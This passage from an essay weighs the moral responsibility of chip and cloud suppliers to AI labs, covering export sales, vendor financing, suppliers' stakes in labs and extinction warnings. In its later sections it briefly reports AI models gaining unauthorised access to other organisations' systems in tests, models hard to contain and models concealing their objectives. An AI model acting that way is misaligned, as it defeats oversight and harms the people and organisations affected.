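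The sales may still make a difference, because Huawei produces far less AI compute than Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computers rented abroad. Huawei expects roughly $12 billion in revenue from its AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Nvidia's data center business took in $107.6 billion, about nine times as much, in just the quarter that ended in October.

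Huawei doesn't have spare chips to sell, either. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (2026), a Ukrainian article citing Reuters, says the company cannot fully meet demand at home and is limiting deliveries abroad. Its next chip, the Ascend 960, goes on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

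Patel asked Huang how Nvidia's chips could be good enough to win the Chinese market if China would do exactly the same things without them. Huang said that people take what they can get when there is nothing better. That explains why Chinese labs buy from Huawei, but it is also an admission that they would have something better if Nvidia sold to them. The blogger thezvi likewise complains that Huang wants to claim both that his sales leave China's compute unchanged and that they matter enormously.

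Huang's better argument is that export controls have already sped up China's chip industry and pushed its AI developers onto domestic hardware. Huawei's expected revenue is up 60% in the same year that Nvidia's share of the market collapsed, which fits his account. But China wanted its own chips anyway, and Huawei would surely have grown somewhat without the controls. If Huang is right, refusing to sell makes the seller easier to replace over time. Anyone who wants to restrict sales has to weigh a few years of delay against less influence afterwards.

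### Full replacement, delay and higher cost

"Others would sell" can describe three quite different results of a refusal, and each calls for different evidence.

- **Full replacement.** The customer gets the same computing power at about the same time and price. To show this, a supplier would need to point to a rival with uncommitted stock that can run the customer's software and a delivery date close to its own. A rival's press release about next year's chip is not enough.
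- **Delay.** The customer gets there later. The evidence is in order backlogs, factory output and the months that engineers need to rewrite software. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* argues that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.
- **Higher cost.** The customer pays more, or uses more chips and power for the same work, and so probably does less of it. Price quotes and measurements of performance per watt would show how much. It would also help to know whether customers who had been refused before had cut their plans.

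The evidence on China mostly points to delay and higher cost. The arms trade is similar, and the Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) argues that this familiar slogan hides how complicated it is for a buyer to switch suppliers. If one cloud company turned away an American lab, the lab could probably find another within months at a higher price, but nobody could replace TSMC that quickly.

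How much a delay helps depends on what people do with it. While Anthropic withheld Mythos, software companies could use the time to repair their products. A two-year delay in which nobody prepares may only postpone the harm.

Suppliers will rarely know which of the three would follow, but they don't need to. Suppose a sale would add a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident that kills a million people, which is 10 expected deaths. If there is a 90% chance that a rival would fill the order completely, refusing still prevents one expected death. Refusing also prevents only a tenth of the expected good the customer would have done, since the customer could do the same good with a rival's chips. When a supplier is easy to replace, most of what it gives up by refusing is its own profit.

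Turning a lab away may also leave the public worse off if the lab moves from a cautious cloud company to a host that never asks questions. This is a respectable reason to keep a customer, provided that the company does ask questions and can name the rival it is worried about.

Some people would refuse to supply a customer even if a rival were certain to step in. *Complicity and Causality* (Gardner, 2007) opens with Solzhenitsyn's remark that a lie may come into the world, even dominate it, "but not through me". This reason for refusing is stronger when the customer is committing an atrocity than when the customer is a lab running a risk.

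### What other people's choices change

Several people must make choices before a chip can contribute to a catastrophe, and each of them could choose otherwise. English and American law gives such choices great weight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later person's voluntary act can "break the causal chain" if that person is a responsible agent and brings about the harm intentionally or, sometimes, recklessly. Negligence alone doesn't break it.

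Under this rule, if a terrorist deliberately used a model to make a weapon, the suppliers would normally not count as a legal cause of the harm, but they still could if a lab carelessly lost control of a model. Oddly, a supplier could therefore be more exposed to a claim that it helped cause an accident than to a claim that it caused an attack, although victims would still have to prove that the supplier itself was at fault. Victims of deliberate attacks would have to rely on the law of complicity.

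There are good moral reasons to give some weight to a supplier's distance from the harm. A company can't supervise everyone who handles its product, and it is usually entitled to expect others to do their jobs. The last person to decide also tends to know the most. A lab's staff can test a model for risks that ASML would have to guess at.

But one party's responsibility doesn't always shrink when another party shares it. When two careless acts combine to injure someone, each wrongdoer can be legally liable for the whole injury. Someone else's later choice also excuses the earlier party less if the earlier party could foresee it. Someone who lends a gun to a neighbour who has been threatening his wife has little defence in the fact that the neighbour pulled the trigger.

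A supplier should rely on the companies after it in the supply chain only to the extent that they make their own checks. ASML can reasonably assume that TSMC, Nvidia and the export authorities will check where the chips go, but if each of them assumes that the next one will check, nobody will. A cloud company has the least excuse for this assumption, because only the lab comes after it, and it is the lab whose care is in doubt.

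## When does a supplier become a partner in the venture?

Several of the companies that sell compute to AI labs also own shares in them, lend them money or guarantee their bills. This could make them co-venturers, who share the labs' aims and risks as well as their profits. American law defines a partner more narrowly, as a co-owner who is liable for the firm's debts and wrongs, whereas a shareholder can normally lose only what it invested. Suppliers often call the labs partners in press releases, but they wouldn't accept that liability. The moral question is whether their deals involve them in the labs' work enough that they should answer for how the labs do it.

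### What suppliers have promised, and what they have paid

Companies usually announce the most they might invest if the lab meets every condition. The money they have actually paid can be much less.

Anthropic's figures are the clearest because it had to disclose them before selling shares to the public. In April 2026, Google committed up to $40 billion, with $10 billion immediately and the rest dependent on milestones (Fortune, 2026). Amazon promised $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later (Axios, *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*, 2026). Zinner (2026) reviewed the registration statement that Anthropic filed in October in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Under the new agreements, Google had bought about $10 billion of shares and Amazon about $5 billion. Google still had up to $20 billion to provide, none of which Anthropic had drawn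 by June 30, and Amazon up to $15 billion.

Both companies had also invested in earlier years. Amazon still holds $6.2 billion of old interest-free loans to Anthropic, because turning them into shares would push it over the 12% limit on its stake. The limit for Google is 14.99%, and Fortune put Google's stake at about 14%.

Anthropic has promised its suppliers far more than they have invested in it. Over the next seven to ten years, it must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts its total compute commitments at $895.4 billion. Some of its deals are easier to leave. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion, but after early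 2027 either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

OpenAI has made no such filing. By September 2025, Microsoft, OpenAI's oldest large backer, had paid $11.6 billion of the $13 billion it had promised. A restructuring the next month left Microsoft with a stake of about 27%, which later share sales have probably reduced. In the same deal, OpenAI committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Cape Fear Advisors found in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that close to half of the $34 billion in costs on an OpenAI income statement went to Microsoft.

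Nvidia's investment in OpenAI shrank between announcement and payment. In September 2025, Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. By April 2026, Patel cited reports of up to $30 billion, and Huang spoke of an investment on that scale. Nvidia has also agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*, Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock in the nine months to October 25, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier. That total includes firms that aren't labs.

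AMD, Nvidia's smaller rival, did the reverse and offered its customer shares in itself. In October 2025 it gave OpenAI the right, called a warrant, to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it buys up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and as AMD's share price reaches set targets, the last of which is $600. The warrant works like a discount that AMD pays in stock.

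Other suppliers borrow to build data centers for a particular lab. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts Oracle's signed AI compute contracts at about $300 billion, all from OpenAI. Oracle has to pay for buildings and chips long before OpenAI pays the rent, and in February 2026 it said it would raise $45–50 billion that year by borrowing and selling shares. CoreWeave borrows against its chips and its customers' contracts. Patel mentioned reports that Nvidia had invested $2 billion in CoreWeave and agreed to back it for up to $6.3 billion more.

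Nvidia's largest guarantee is for a site in Ohio that the developer SB Energy is building. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the site would house Nvidia systems leased to OpenAI. Nvidia is providing $105 billion of credit support for the project, out of its $118 billion of guarantees, according to Osmonbekov. A guarantor pays only if somebody else fails to, so Nvidia might never spend any of this. But without the guarantee, lenders would presumably have charged more or refused to lend.

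### How vendor financing works

Vendor financing is money that a seller lends to or invests in a customer, who spends it on the seller's products. Suppose a chipmaker with a 70% gross margin invests in a lab:

1. The chipmaker pays the lab $10 billion for new shares.
2. The lab spends all $10 billion on the chipmaker's products, so the cash comes back.
3. The chipmaker spends $3 billion making those products.
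4. The chipmaker now has a $10 billion stake and $3 billion less cash. The lab has $10 billion of chips, and its earlier shareholders own a smaller share of it.

If we ignore tax and any sales the chipmaker would have made anyway, it has spent about $3 billion for a $10 billion stake. The stake could lose 70% of its value before the chipmaker was worse off. At NVIDIA's latest margin of 74.8%, the cost would be about $2.5 billion.

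The sales it would have made anyway matter a great deal, though. The full cost of the stake is

$$\text{cost} = I\,\bigl[1 - m(1 - s)\bigr]$$

where $I$ is the investment, $m$ is the gross margin and $s$ is the share of the lab's purchases that the chipmaker would otherwise have sold to this lab or to someone else.

The stake costs the chipmaker $6.5 billion if it would have made half the sales anyway, and the full $10 billion if it would have made all of them. Huang told Patel that Nvidia was short of GPUs. If so, other customers would have bought most of those chips, and Nvidia was probably getting much less of a bargain in 2026 than the simple example suggests. It could still benefit later if a lab that builds its software around Nvidia's chips keeps buying them.

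A lab also can't spend everything on chips. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), Huang said that a one-gigawatt data center costs $50–60 billion, including about $15–17 billion for land, power and the building. If the lab spent its $10 billion in those proportions, at most about $7 billion would reach the chipmaker, and the stake would cost at least $5 billion.

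Broadcom, which works with Google on its TPUs, has a simpler arrangement with Anthropic. It leases chips to an Anthropic subsidiary and finances the lease itself by accepting up to $42 billion of notes, or promises to pay later, in place of the quarterly rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that Anthropic can never draw the money as cash. Broadcom normally charges 9% a year and adds the interest to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of deferred rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years.

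Investors worry that such deals make demand look stronger than it is. James Kisner, an analyst quoted by Osmonbekov, said Nvidia is "double exposed", because a slump would hurt both its chip sales and the value of its stakes. That is mainly a problem for Nvidia's shareholders. For everyone else, it matters more that vendor financing helps labs get chips they might not have been able to afford.

### What a stake changes

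How much a stake affects a supplier's motives depends on the size of the stake. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion at the end of September. A 10% rise in their value would gain Amazon about $24 billion. That is more than two years of Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon, which also have to cover Amazon's costs. Amazon now has more reason to care about Anthropic's success than about Anthropic's cloud bills.

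Nvidia, by contrast, would want the labs to buy more chips even if it owned no part of them, so its shares add little to its motive. Its shareholdings produced net gains of $1.8 billion in a quarter when its net profit was $65.3 billion.

The deals also encourage growth. Amazon releases its remaining money in $5 billion portions as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity, and part of Google's money depends on revenue, but neither kind of target concerns safety. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August that the labs' growth is "limited by compute", which is what Nvidia sells.

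The minimum payments make slowing down more expensive. Anthropic owes the three cloud companies about $34 billion a year on average, so six months of payments equal its revenue for the third quarter of 2026, $17 billion. A lab that paused training for safety reasons could use some of the idle machines to serve customers, but it would still owe the money. This could affect its decision about whether to pause, even if nobody intended that.

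Shared aims differ from shared profit. The philosopher Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), argues that people act together when each has a "participatory intention", an intention to do their part in something the group will achieve. He holds each participant accountable for what the group does, even if that person's part made no difference. His best-known example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, where so many aircraft took part that no single crew changed the result. If Kutz is right, participants can't excuse themselves by saying that someone else would have done the same.

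TSMC has no such intention about any lab's model when it fills an order. Huang did seem to have one. He told Patel that he was delighted to help both OpenAI and Anthropic scale, and said of OpenAI, "I want them to exist." An executive could say something similar about any good customer, but Nvidia also committed billions of dollars and assigned engineers to the labs.

A lab and its partners share the goal of building powerful models, but none of them wants a catastrophe. A getaway driver who agrees to a robbery shares responsibility for it. If one of the robbers shoots a guard, we would blame the driver more if he had known they were carrying loaded guns. Similarly, a supplier that has become a partner is responsible for the risks it knew the lab was taking to reach their shared goal, though not for everything that goes wrong at the lab.

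Joint design makes it harder for a supplier to claim that it only sells a standard product. Anthropic's engineers help Amazon develop its Trainium chips, and Anthropic calls Amazon's cloud arm its "primary cloud provider and training partner" in a funding announcement published by the investor GIC. Nvidia describes its arrangement with Anthropic as a "deep technology partnership". A lab and a chip designer are working on the same problem if the lab tells the designer what its next model will need and the designer changes the chip to suit.

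Exclusive terms also bind a supplier to a lab. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025 and had the first chance to supply new capacity until that October. During those years, OpenAI could hardly have trained its models without Microsoft's continued agreement. Such terms are now less common at the frontier. The three biggest cloud companies all offer Claude, for example.

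### An arms dealer with shares in one side

An ordinary arms dealer makes money whoever wins. But a dealer who also owned a share of the oil fields that one army was trying to capture would want that army to win, and soon. The dealer would send that army its best rifles first, accept late payment and perhaps offer advice on tactics. Most people would say this dealer had joined the war.

Even for a dealer who holds shares, helping the army win might be admirable if the army is defending its own oil fields against an invader. But the shares give the dealer a reason to care about how the army fights as well as whether it wins, and they make it reasonable for others to ask what the dealer did about war crimes it heard of.

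Amazon's large stake in Anthropic resembles this dealer's position. Nvidia is more like a dealer with shares in every army. Huang told Patel that Nvidia tries not to pick winners and that "when I invest in one of them, I invest in all of them". Such an investor doesn't mind who wins but would like everyone to keep buying. Investing in several labs may also be reassuring, because a disaster at one would probably reduce the value of all of them, which gives the investor some reason to discourage each from cutting corners to beat the others.

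The comparison with war fails in one important respect, because a lab's success could benefit nearly everybody, including people who own none of its shares, while an army's success usually harms the people it defeats. The objection to a supplier owning a stake in a lab is that it might make the supplier too tolerant of risk, and whether that objection holds depends on how the supplier behaves.

### How suppliers defend their investments

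One defence is that a minority shareholder has little control. Anthropic's case supports this, because Amazon and Google hold nonvoting shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders have 50.1% of the general vote and an independent trust can choose most of the board. Weak control limits what we can blame a supplier for failing to prevent, but it doesn't show that the supplier is a bystander, since someone can help finance a project and want it to succeed without being in charge of it.

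Suppliers also have influence that doesn't come from votes. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, Microsoft learned of it only shortly before the public did. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and OpenAI reinstated him within five days of his dismissal.

Huang has mostly defended Nvidia's investments as good business. In November 2025 he said it was important that Nvidia's chips power all the leading AI models (Fortune, 2025). He told Patel that Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic early and that Anthropic had used their compute in return. He regretted that Nvidia hadn't been ready to do the same.

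This is not inherently sinister. Carmakers have lent money to car buyers for a century, and nobody thinks the loans make them partners in whatever the buyers do with their cars. But a loan gives a supplier different incentives from a stake in a lab. A lender gets back a fixed sum at best, so it usually prefers a cautious borrower. A shareholder can lose only its investment but keeps a share of any success, however large, so it may welcome a gamble that a lender would oppose. Broadcom, as a lender, has less reason than Amazon, a shareholder, to want Anthropic to take risks.

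Huang also said that the labs "had no other options", because venture capitalists would never have invested $5–10 billion in one, and that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's support. He meant these remarks as reasons to invest, and they may be good ones. But they weaken the claim that suppliers merely follow demand. If he is right, the labs needed the suppliers' money as well as their chips, and a supplier that creates a customer bears more responsibility than one that sells to an existing customer.

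The best defence of a supplier's stake in a lab is that it may give the supplier leverage for safety. An investor can ask for evidence of safety before it pays the next instalment, and a lab that needs the money has a reason to provide it. Google and Amazon have already tied money to milestones, and a contract could include an outside safety test as easily as a revenue target.

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint safety board to review new models before release, which shows that an investor and a lab can agree on safety checks. But in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that the board had not reviewed the test in advance, though the board approved it later. In this case the investor skipped the check,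 apparently because it wanted the product.

A stake counts in a supplier's favour only if the supplier uses the influence it brings. An investor that can show it asked a question, accepted a delay or held back a payment is in a better position than a seller with no influence, but an investor that never uses its leverage is in a worse position than that seller.

### From plain seller to co-venturer

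The table ranks supplier relationships from the simplest sale to the closest partnership in the venture. It ranks relationships rather than companies because one company can have several. Nvidia, for example, is an ordinary seller to a university that buys 500 chips.

| Supplier | Share in gains or losses | Part in the lab's work | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Payment for chips | None directly | Plain seller |
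| ASML | Payment for machines; about 11% of the French lab Mistral | Little | Plain seller, except to Mistral |
| Memory makers | Payment, plus some Anthropic shares | Little | Seller with a side bet |
| SpaceX, renting to Anthropic | Rent, which either side can end | Hosting | Landlord, and a rival |
| Oracle and CoreWeave | Large losses if OpenAI cannot pay | Sites built for the lab | Landlord who depends on the tenant |
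| AMD | Its own shares, promised to OpenAI | Chips planned with the lab | Seller tied to its customer |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion of credit to Anthropic | Helps design the TPUs | Lender and designer |
| Nvidia | Stakes in several labs, plus guarantees | Engineers who speed up models | Part seller, part co-venturer |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Very large stakes | Chips, clusters and sale of the models | Co-venturer |
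| Google | About 14% of Anthropic, and all of its own lab | The same, plus its own frontier models | Co-venturer and developer |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. Oracle shares OpenAI's risks but has no large stake in its success, so it might reasonably be quite cautious on OpenAI's behalf, or so desperate for rent that it supports anything that brings in revenue. Owning shares isn't enough to make a supplier a partner, as the memory makers show. Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix joined Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, but they make a standard product and have little to do with how Anthropic trains its models.

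Nvidia is less of a partner than Amazon because it supports rival labs and makes nearly all its money from sales. Its engineers and guarantees still make it much more of a partner than an ordinary chip seller. Its $30 billion for OpenAI would pay for about half of a one-gigawatt data center at Huang's prices.

Google is responsible for frontier AI even without a partnership, because it builds frontier models itself and owes the public whatever any other lab owes. The same is true of SpaceX, which owns xAI, and increasingly of Microsoft and Amazon, which also train their own models. When one of these companies supplies a rival, it already employs people who know how such models can fail and which tests a careful lab would run, so it can't plausibly claim that it doesn't know what to ask.

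## Do AI labs' warnings of extinction put their suppliers on notice?

Several AI labs that buy from chip and cloud suppliers have warned in public that their technology might kill everyone. A supplier that builds no frontier models of its own could still say that it can't judge how dangerous they are. Whether the labs' warnings change what the supplier owes other people depends on what counts as knowing about a danger.

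### Knowledge, blindness and notice

Suppose a company sells a paint factory a solvent that explodes if it gets too hot. The seller has actual knowledge of the danger if its own chemists have tested the solvent and told the managers. If nobody tested it, but any competent chemical firm would have, a court may find that the seller should have known, and treat the seller much as if it had known.

Wilful blindness is worse than carelessness. A seller is wilfully blind if it suspects that its solvent is unstable and cancels the test to avoid finding out. In a 2011 patent case about deep fryers, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The company in that case had copied a rival's fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying.

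A seller can be on notice without knowing any of this. If the factory's manager calls to say that a drum has swollen in the sun and may explode, the seller can't yet tell whether the manager is right, but it can no longer ignore the possibility. If it asks no questions and a drum kills a passer-by, few people will accept "we didn't know" as an excuse.

Notice matters most for AI because nobody has actual knowledge that frontier AI will cause a catastrophe. The judges in the Zyklon B trials could ask what Tesch knew about killings that had already happened, but a chip supplier has only been warned of something that may never happen. How much the supplier must do in response depends on who gives the warning, how precise it is and how bad the outcome would be.

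### Who has given the warnings

In 2022, before most of the public had heard of chatbots, the group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers. The typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe (Fortune, 2026). The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* said in one sentence that preventing extinction by AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei) signed it. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

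Some suppliers' executives signed too. The Center for AI Safety lists Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. It also lists James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, Tomas Pfister, the head of AI research at Google Cloud, and Martin Bouchard, chief executive of the data-center company QScale. Nobody from Amazon had signed when CIO Dive reported on the statement, and nobody from Nvidia is among the hundreds of names that the Center displays first. The signatures didn't commit anyone's employer, but Microsoft can't claim to be unaware of a danger that its chief technology officer publicly acknowledged.

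The warnings became more urgent in 2026. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs called for tools to slow down automated AI development. In September a researcher, Coxon, left Anthropic, saying that labs were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the risk at more than 10% within a decade, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He said that current models posed little risk, but he was concerned about superintelligence, which might emerge once AI systems help build ever more capable successors.

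Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports his September warning that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet.

In October, Anthropic had to describe its risks to prospective shareholders, in a filing that spent more than 90 pages on them. It says that people inside and outside the company fear "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers build or run advanced AI without proper safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its existing safeguards "are incomplete". The company also said that its best models had shown abilities that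 could meaningfully help someone trying to make chemical or biological weapons. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports the company's disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found no evidence that those models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

The most specific warning came on November 24 in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. They said that many employees of the two labs no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Because the sources were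 anonymous, suppliers can't easily tell how widespread these views are, but unlike ordinary newspaper readers, they can ask the labs.

### What suppliers have acknowledged

Nvidia has written its own account of the risks of frontier AI. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company assesses the models it develops. Nvidia said none of these was a frontier model, but the document lists four hazards that frontier models could pose: attacks on computer systems, help with weapons of mass destruction, manipulation of the public and large-scale discrimination. It puts frontier models in the highest of five risk classes, for which an independent committee has to approve a detailed assessment. As a last resort, Nvidia would withdraw or delete a dangerous model.

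The assessment scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

$$\text{risk} = \text{likelihood} \times \text{severity} \times \text{observability}$$

Each factor is scored from 1 to 4, and a hazard that is hard to detect or predict gets a higher score for observability. Severity depends on how long the harm lasts and how suddenly it starts, but not on how many people it hurts. A fault that instantly and permanently disabled one warehouse camera could therefore score as high as one that killed a million people. Loss of control isn't one of the four hazards, although a model that acts without human approval automatically goes into the top class.

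None of this covers the models that customers train on Nvidia's chips, and a chip seller can't test a model it doesn't have. But Nvidia can't plausibly dismiss worries about frontier models as an eccentricity it doesn't share, because its own rules would send any such model to a special committee.

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's patching programme, gave suppliers more direct information because partners could use Claude Mythos Preview themselves. The launch partners included Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Broadcom. According to Barry, Anthropic expected other labs to reach similar capability within six to eighteen months. Barry also notes that Huang never mentioned Nvidia's part in the programme when Patel questioned him about Mythos.

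A company could join Glasswing just to fix its own software, without accepting responsibility for what its chips had helped to create. But the partners had good evidence that a frontier model could find dangerous flaws on a large scale. That puts them on much clearer notice of cyberattacks than of extinction, which Glasswing wasn't about.

### From a warning to a duty

The argument that these warnings create duties runs as follows:

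1. Credible people have warned that frontier AI could kill a very large number of people.
2. Suppliers know about the warnings, and know that labs use their products to build frontier AI.
3. Anyone who contributes substantially to an activity, and has credible notice that it could kill outsiders, must make reasonable inquiries.
4. Those inquiries could tell a supplier something useful about a particular lab or project.
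5. A supplier that finds a serious danger, and can reduce it at a reasonable cost, must act.

If all five premises are true, suppliers must start asking questions now, but they need to act only if the answers are bad enough. They could ask for a precaution, delay a delivery, alert a government or refuse to sell. The large suppliers can hardly deny the second premise, but the other four need more defence.

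### Are the warnings credible?

In his March interview with Stratechery, Huang questioned the motives of some "doomers", saying that frightening talk sometimes helped people raise money or secure "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. But he was mostly worried about the effects. Doomers had more influence in Washington than he had expected, and he thought science-fiction stories were scaring policymakers there who didn't understand the technology. If Americans became too frightened to use AI, he argued, other countries would overtake them, just as the United States had overtaken Europe with technologies that Europeans had largely invented.

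Huang distinguished "genuinely being concerned and warning people" from rhetoric that scares them. His opponents would accept much of this. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also rejects "doomerism", a term he uses for quasi-religious thinking about AI risk as well as the belief that doom is inevitable.

Suppliers can use this distinction to sort the warnings fairly. If someone says what might go wrong and offers evidence, the supplier should respond to the evidence even if it dislikes the tone. Anthropic's admission that four models broke into other organisations' computers gives a supplier much more to respond to than the bare claim that AI could kill everybody.

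Marketing explains some of the warnings better than others. It flatters a lab to suggest that its product could end the world, and Anthropic sells itself partly on safety. Risk disclosures also protect a company against lawsuits from disappointed shareholders, so its lawyers have reason to include every risk they can think of. But marketing doesn't explain why so many professors with nothing to sell signed the 2023 statement, or why employees would tell a reporter that their executives have lost touch with the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, even complained that Anthropic's filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger to sound like a normal company.

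A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a warning false, either. The manager of the paint factory may be right that the drum is about to explode even if he is hoping for a discount.

The experts disagree. The median answer in the 2022 survey was 5%, so about half of the respondents gave that figure or less. Fewer than a fifth of the researchers invited took part, and nobody can check such forecasts against a record of past extinctions. These doubts justify keeping the first inquiry modest, but suppliers should still make one. If half the engineers who inspected a bridge thought it was sound and the other half gave it a one in twenty chance of collapsing, the owner would get someone to take another look.

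Hubinger's reassurance about current models is less useful to suppliers than it sounds, because the chips that labs order today will train later ones.

### Can suppliers leave it to the labs?

Labs know far more about their models than suppliers do, and a chip company's amateur opinions about alignment could do more harm than good. A seller can usually trust an expert customer to protect itself, so a chemical company, for example, doesn't have to teach an oil refinery about fire.

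That trust makes less sense when the expert says it may be losing control of the problem. Anthropic warns in its filing that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, Mills reports. According to Nolan, the filing also says that models increasingly carry out the company's research, including its safety research, and that Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned they are because they are getting better at concealing their objectives.

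In response to the November report, OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. A supplier could reasonably begin by asking to see OpenAI's requirements and asking what would trigger the next delay.

Several parties can each be liable for the same injury, so the labs aren't solely responsible just because they are best placed to prevent harm.

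Suppliers can also point out that Anthropic keeps ordering chips despite its own warnings. One explanation is that it doesn't believe the warnings. Amodei gave another at Davos, which is that a lab can't slow down alone while geopolitical rivals carry on. Since his explanation is at least coherent, the orders don't prove that the warnings are insincere.

A lab's warnings of extinction limit what it can complain about. Anthropic could hardly blame Amazon for delivering what Anthropic had ordered. But a buyer can accept a risk only for itself. If the manager of a paint factory says that the drums may explode and then orders another hundred, the neighbours haven't accepted that risk.

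### How much should a supplier inquire?

Suppose a supplier is about to deliver the cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier. If the warnings are right, the lab's project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. If they are wrong, it has no such chance. A competent inquiry, followed by action on whatever it found, would remove 1% of the danger. All these figures are invented. The expected number of lives that the inquiry saves is

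$$c \times q \times L \times r$$

where $c$ is the supplier's credence in the warnings (how likely it thinks they are to be right), $q$ is the 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, $L$ is the million deaths and $r$ is the 1% reduction. The table again counts a life as $10 million.

| Credence | Expected deaths from the project | Expected deaths prevented | Worth spending | What that might buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
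| 0.1% | 1 | 0.01 | $100,000 | An expert to read the lab's safety reports and send written questions |
| 1% | 10 | 0.1 | $1 million | A small team to interview the lab's staff, with an outside evaluator |
| 10% | 100 | 1 | $10 million | An independent audit with access to the model and incident records |

A cluster like this costs billions of dollars, so even the audit would add well under 1% to the price. Even a supplier that thinks the warnings are almost certainly wrong should therefore ask some questions. Refusing the order is much harder to justify. At 0.1% credence, refusal would prevent at most one expected death and give up whatever good the cluster might have done.

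The calculation assumes a million deaths, though the warnings are about extinction, which would kill about 8,000 times as many people. With the larger number, the formula would justify spending $800 million on questions even if the supplier saw only a 0.1% chance that the warnings were right. Few people would trust a calculation that let anyone with a sufficiently frightening story demand unlimited effort. The proportions are more reliable than the dollar amounts, so a supplier that becomes ten times as confident in the warnings should do a good deal more to check them.

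The value of $r$ also depends on what the supplier would do with the answers. If it would ship the chips no matter what it learned, $r$ is zero and the inquiry is a waste of money.

### A dangerous industry or a dangerous project?

Critics are right that most of the warnings are too general to guide any one sale. Nvidia can't use a warning that AI might kill everyone to decide which orders to worry about. Such warnings do support general precautions, such as asking every customer that is building a frontier cluster the same questions about testing and containment, but they don't justify cutting off one lab while supplying its rival.

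Particular notice concerns an identifiable project. Every solvent company knows that solvents burn, but when a customer's manager calls about a drum in a particular yard, the seller can tell the manager to move it. Particular notice calls for a faster and firmer response than general knowledge of a risk, because the danger is specific and may be close.

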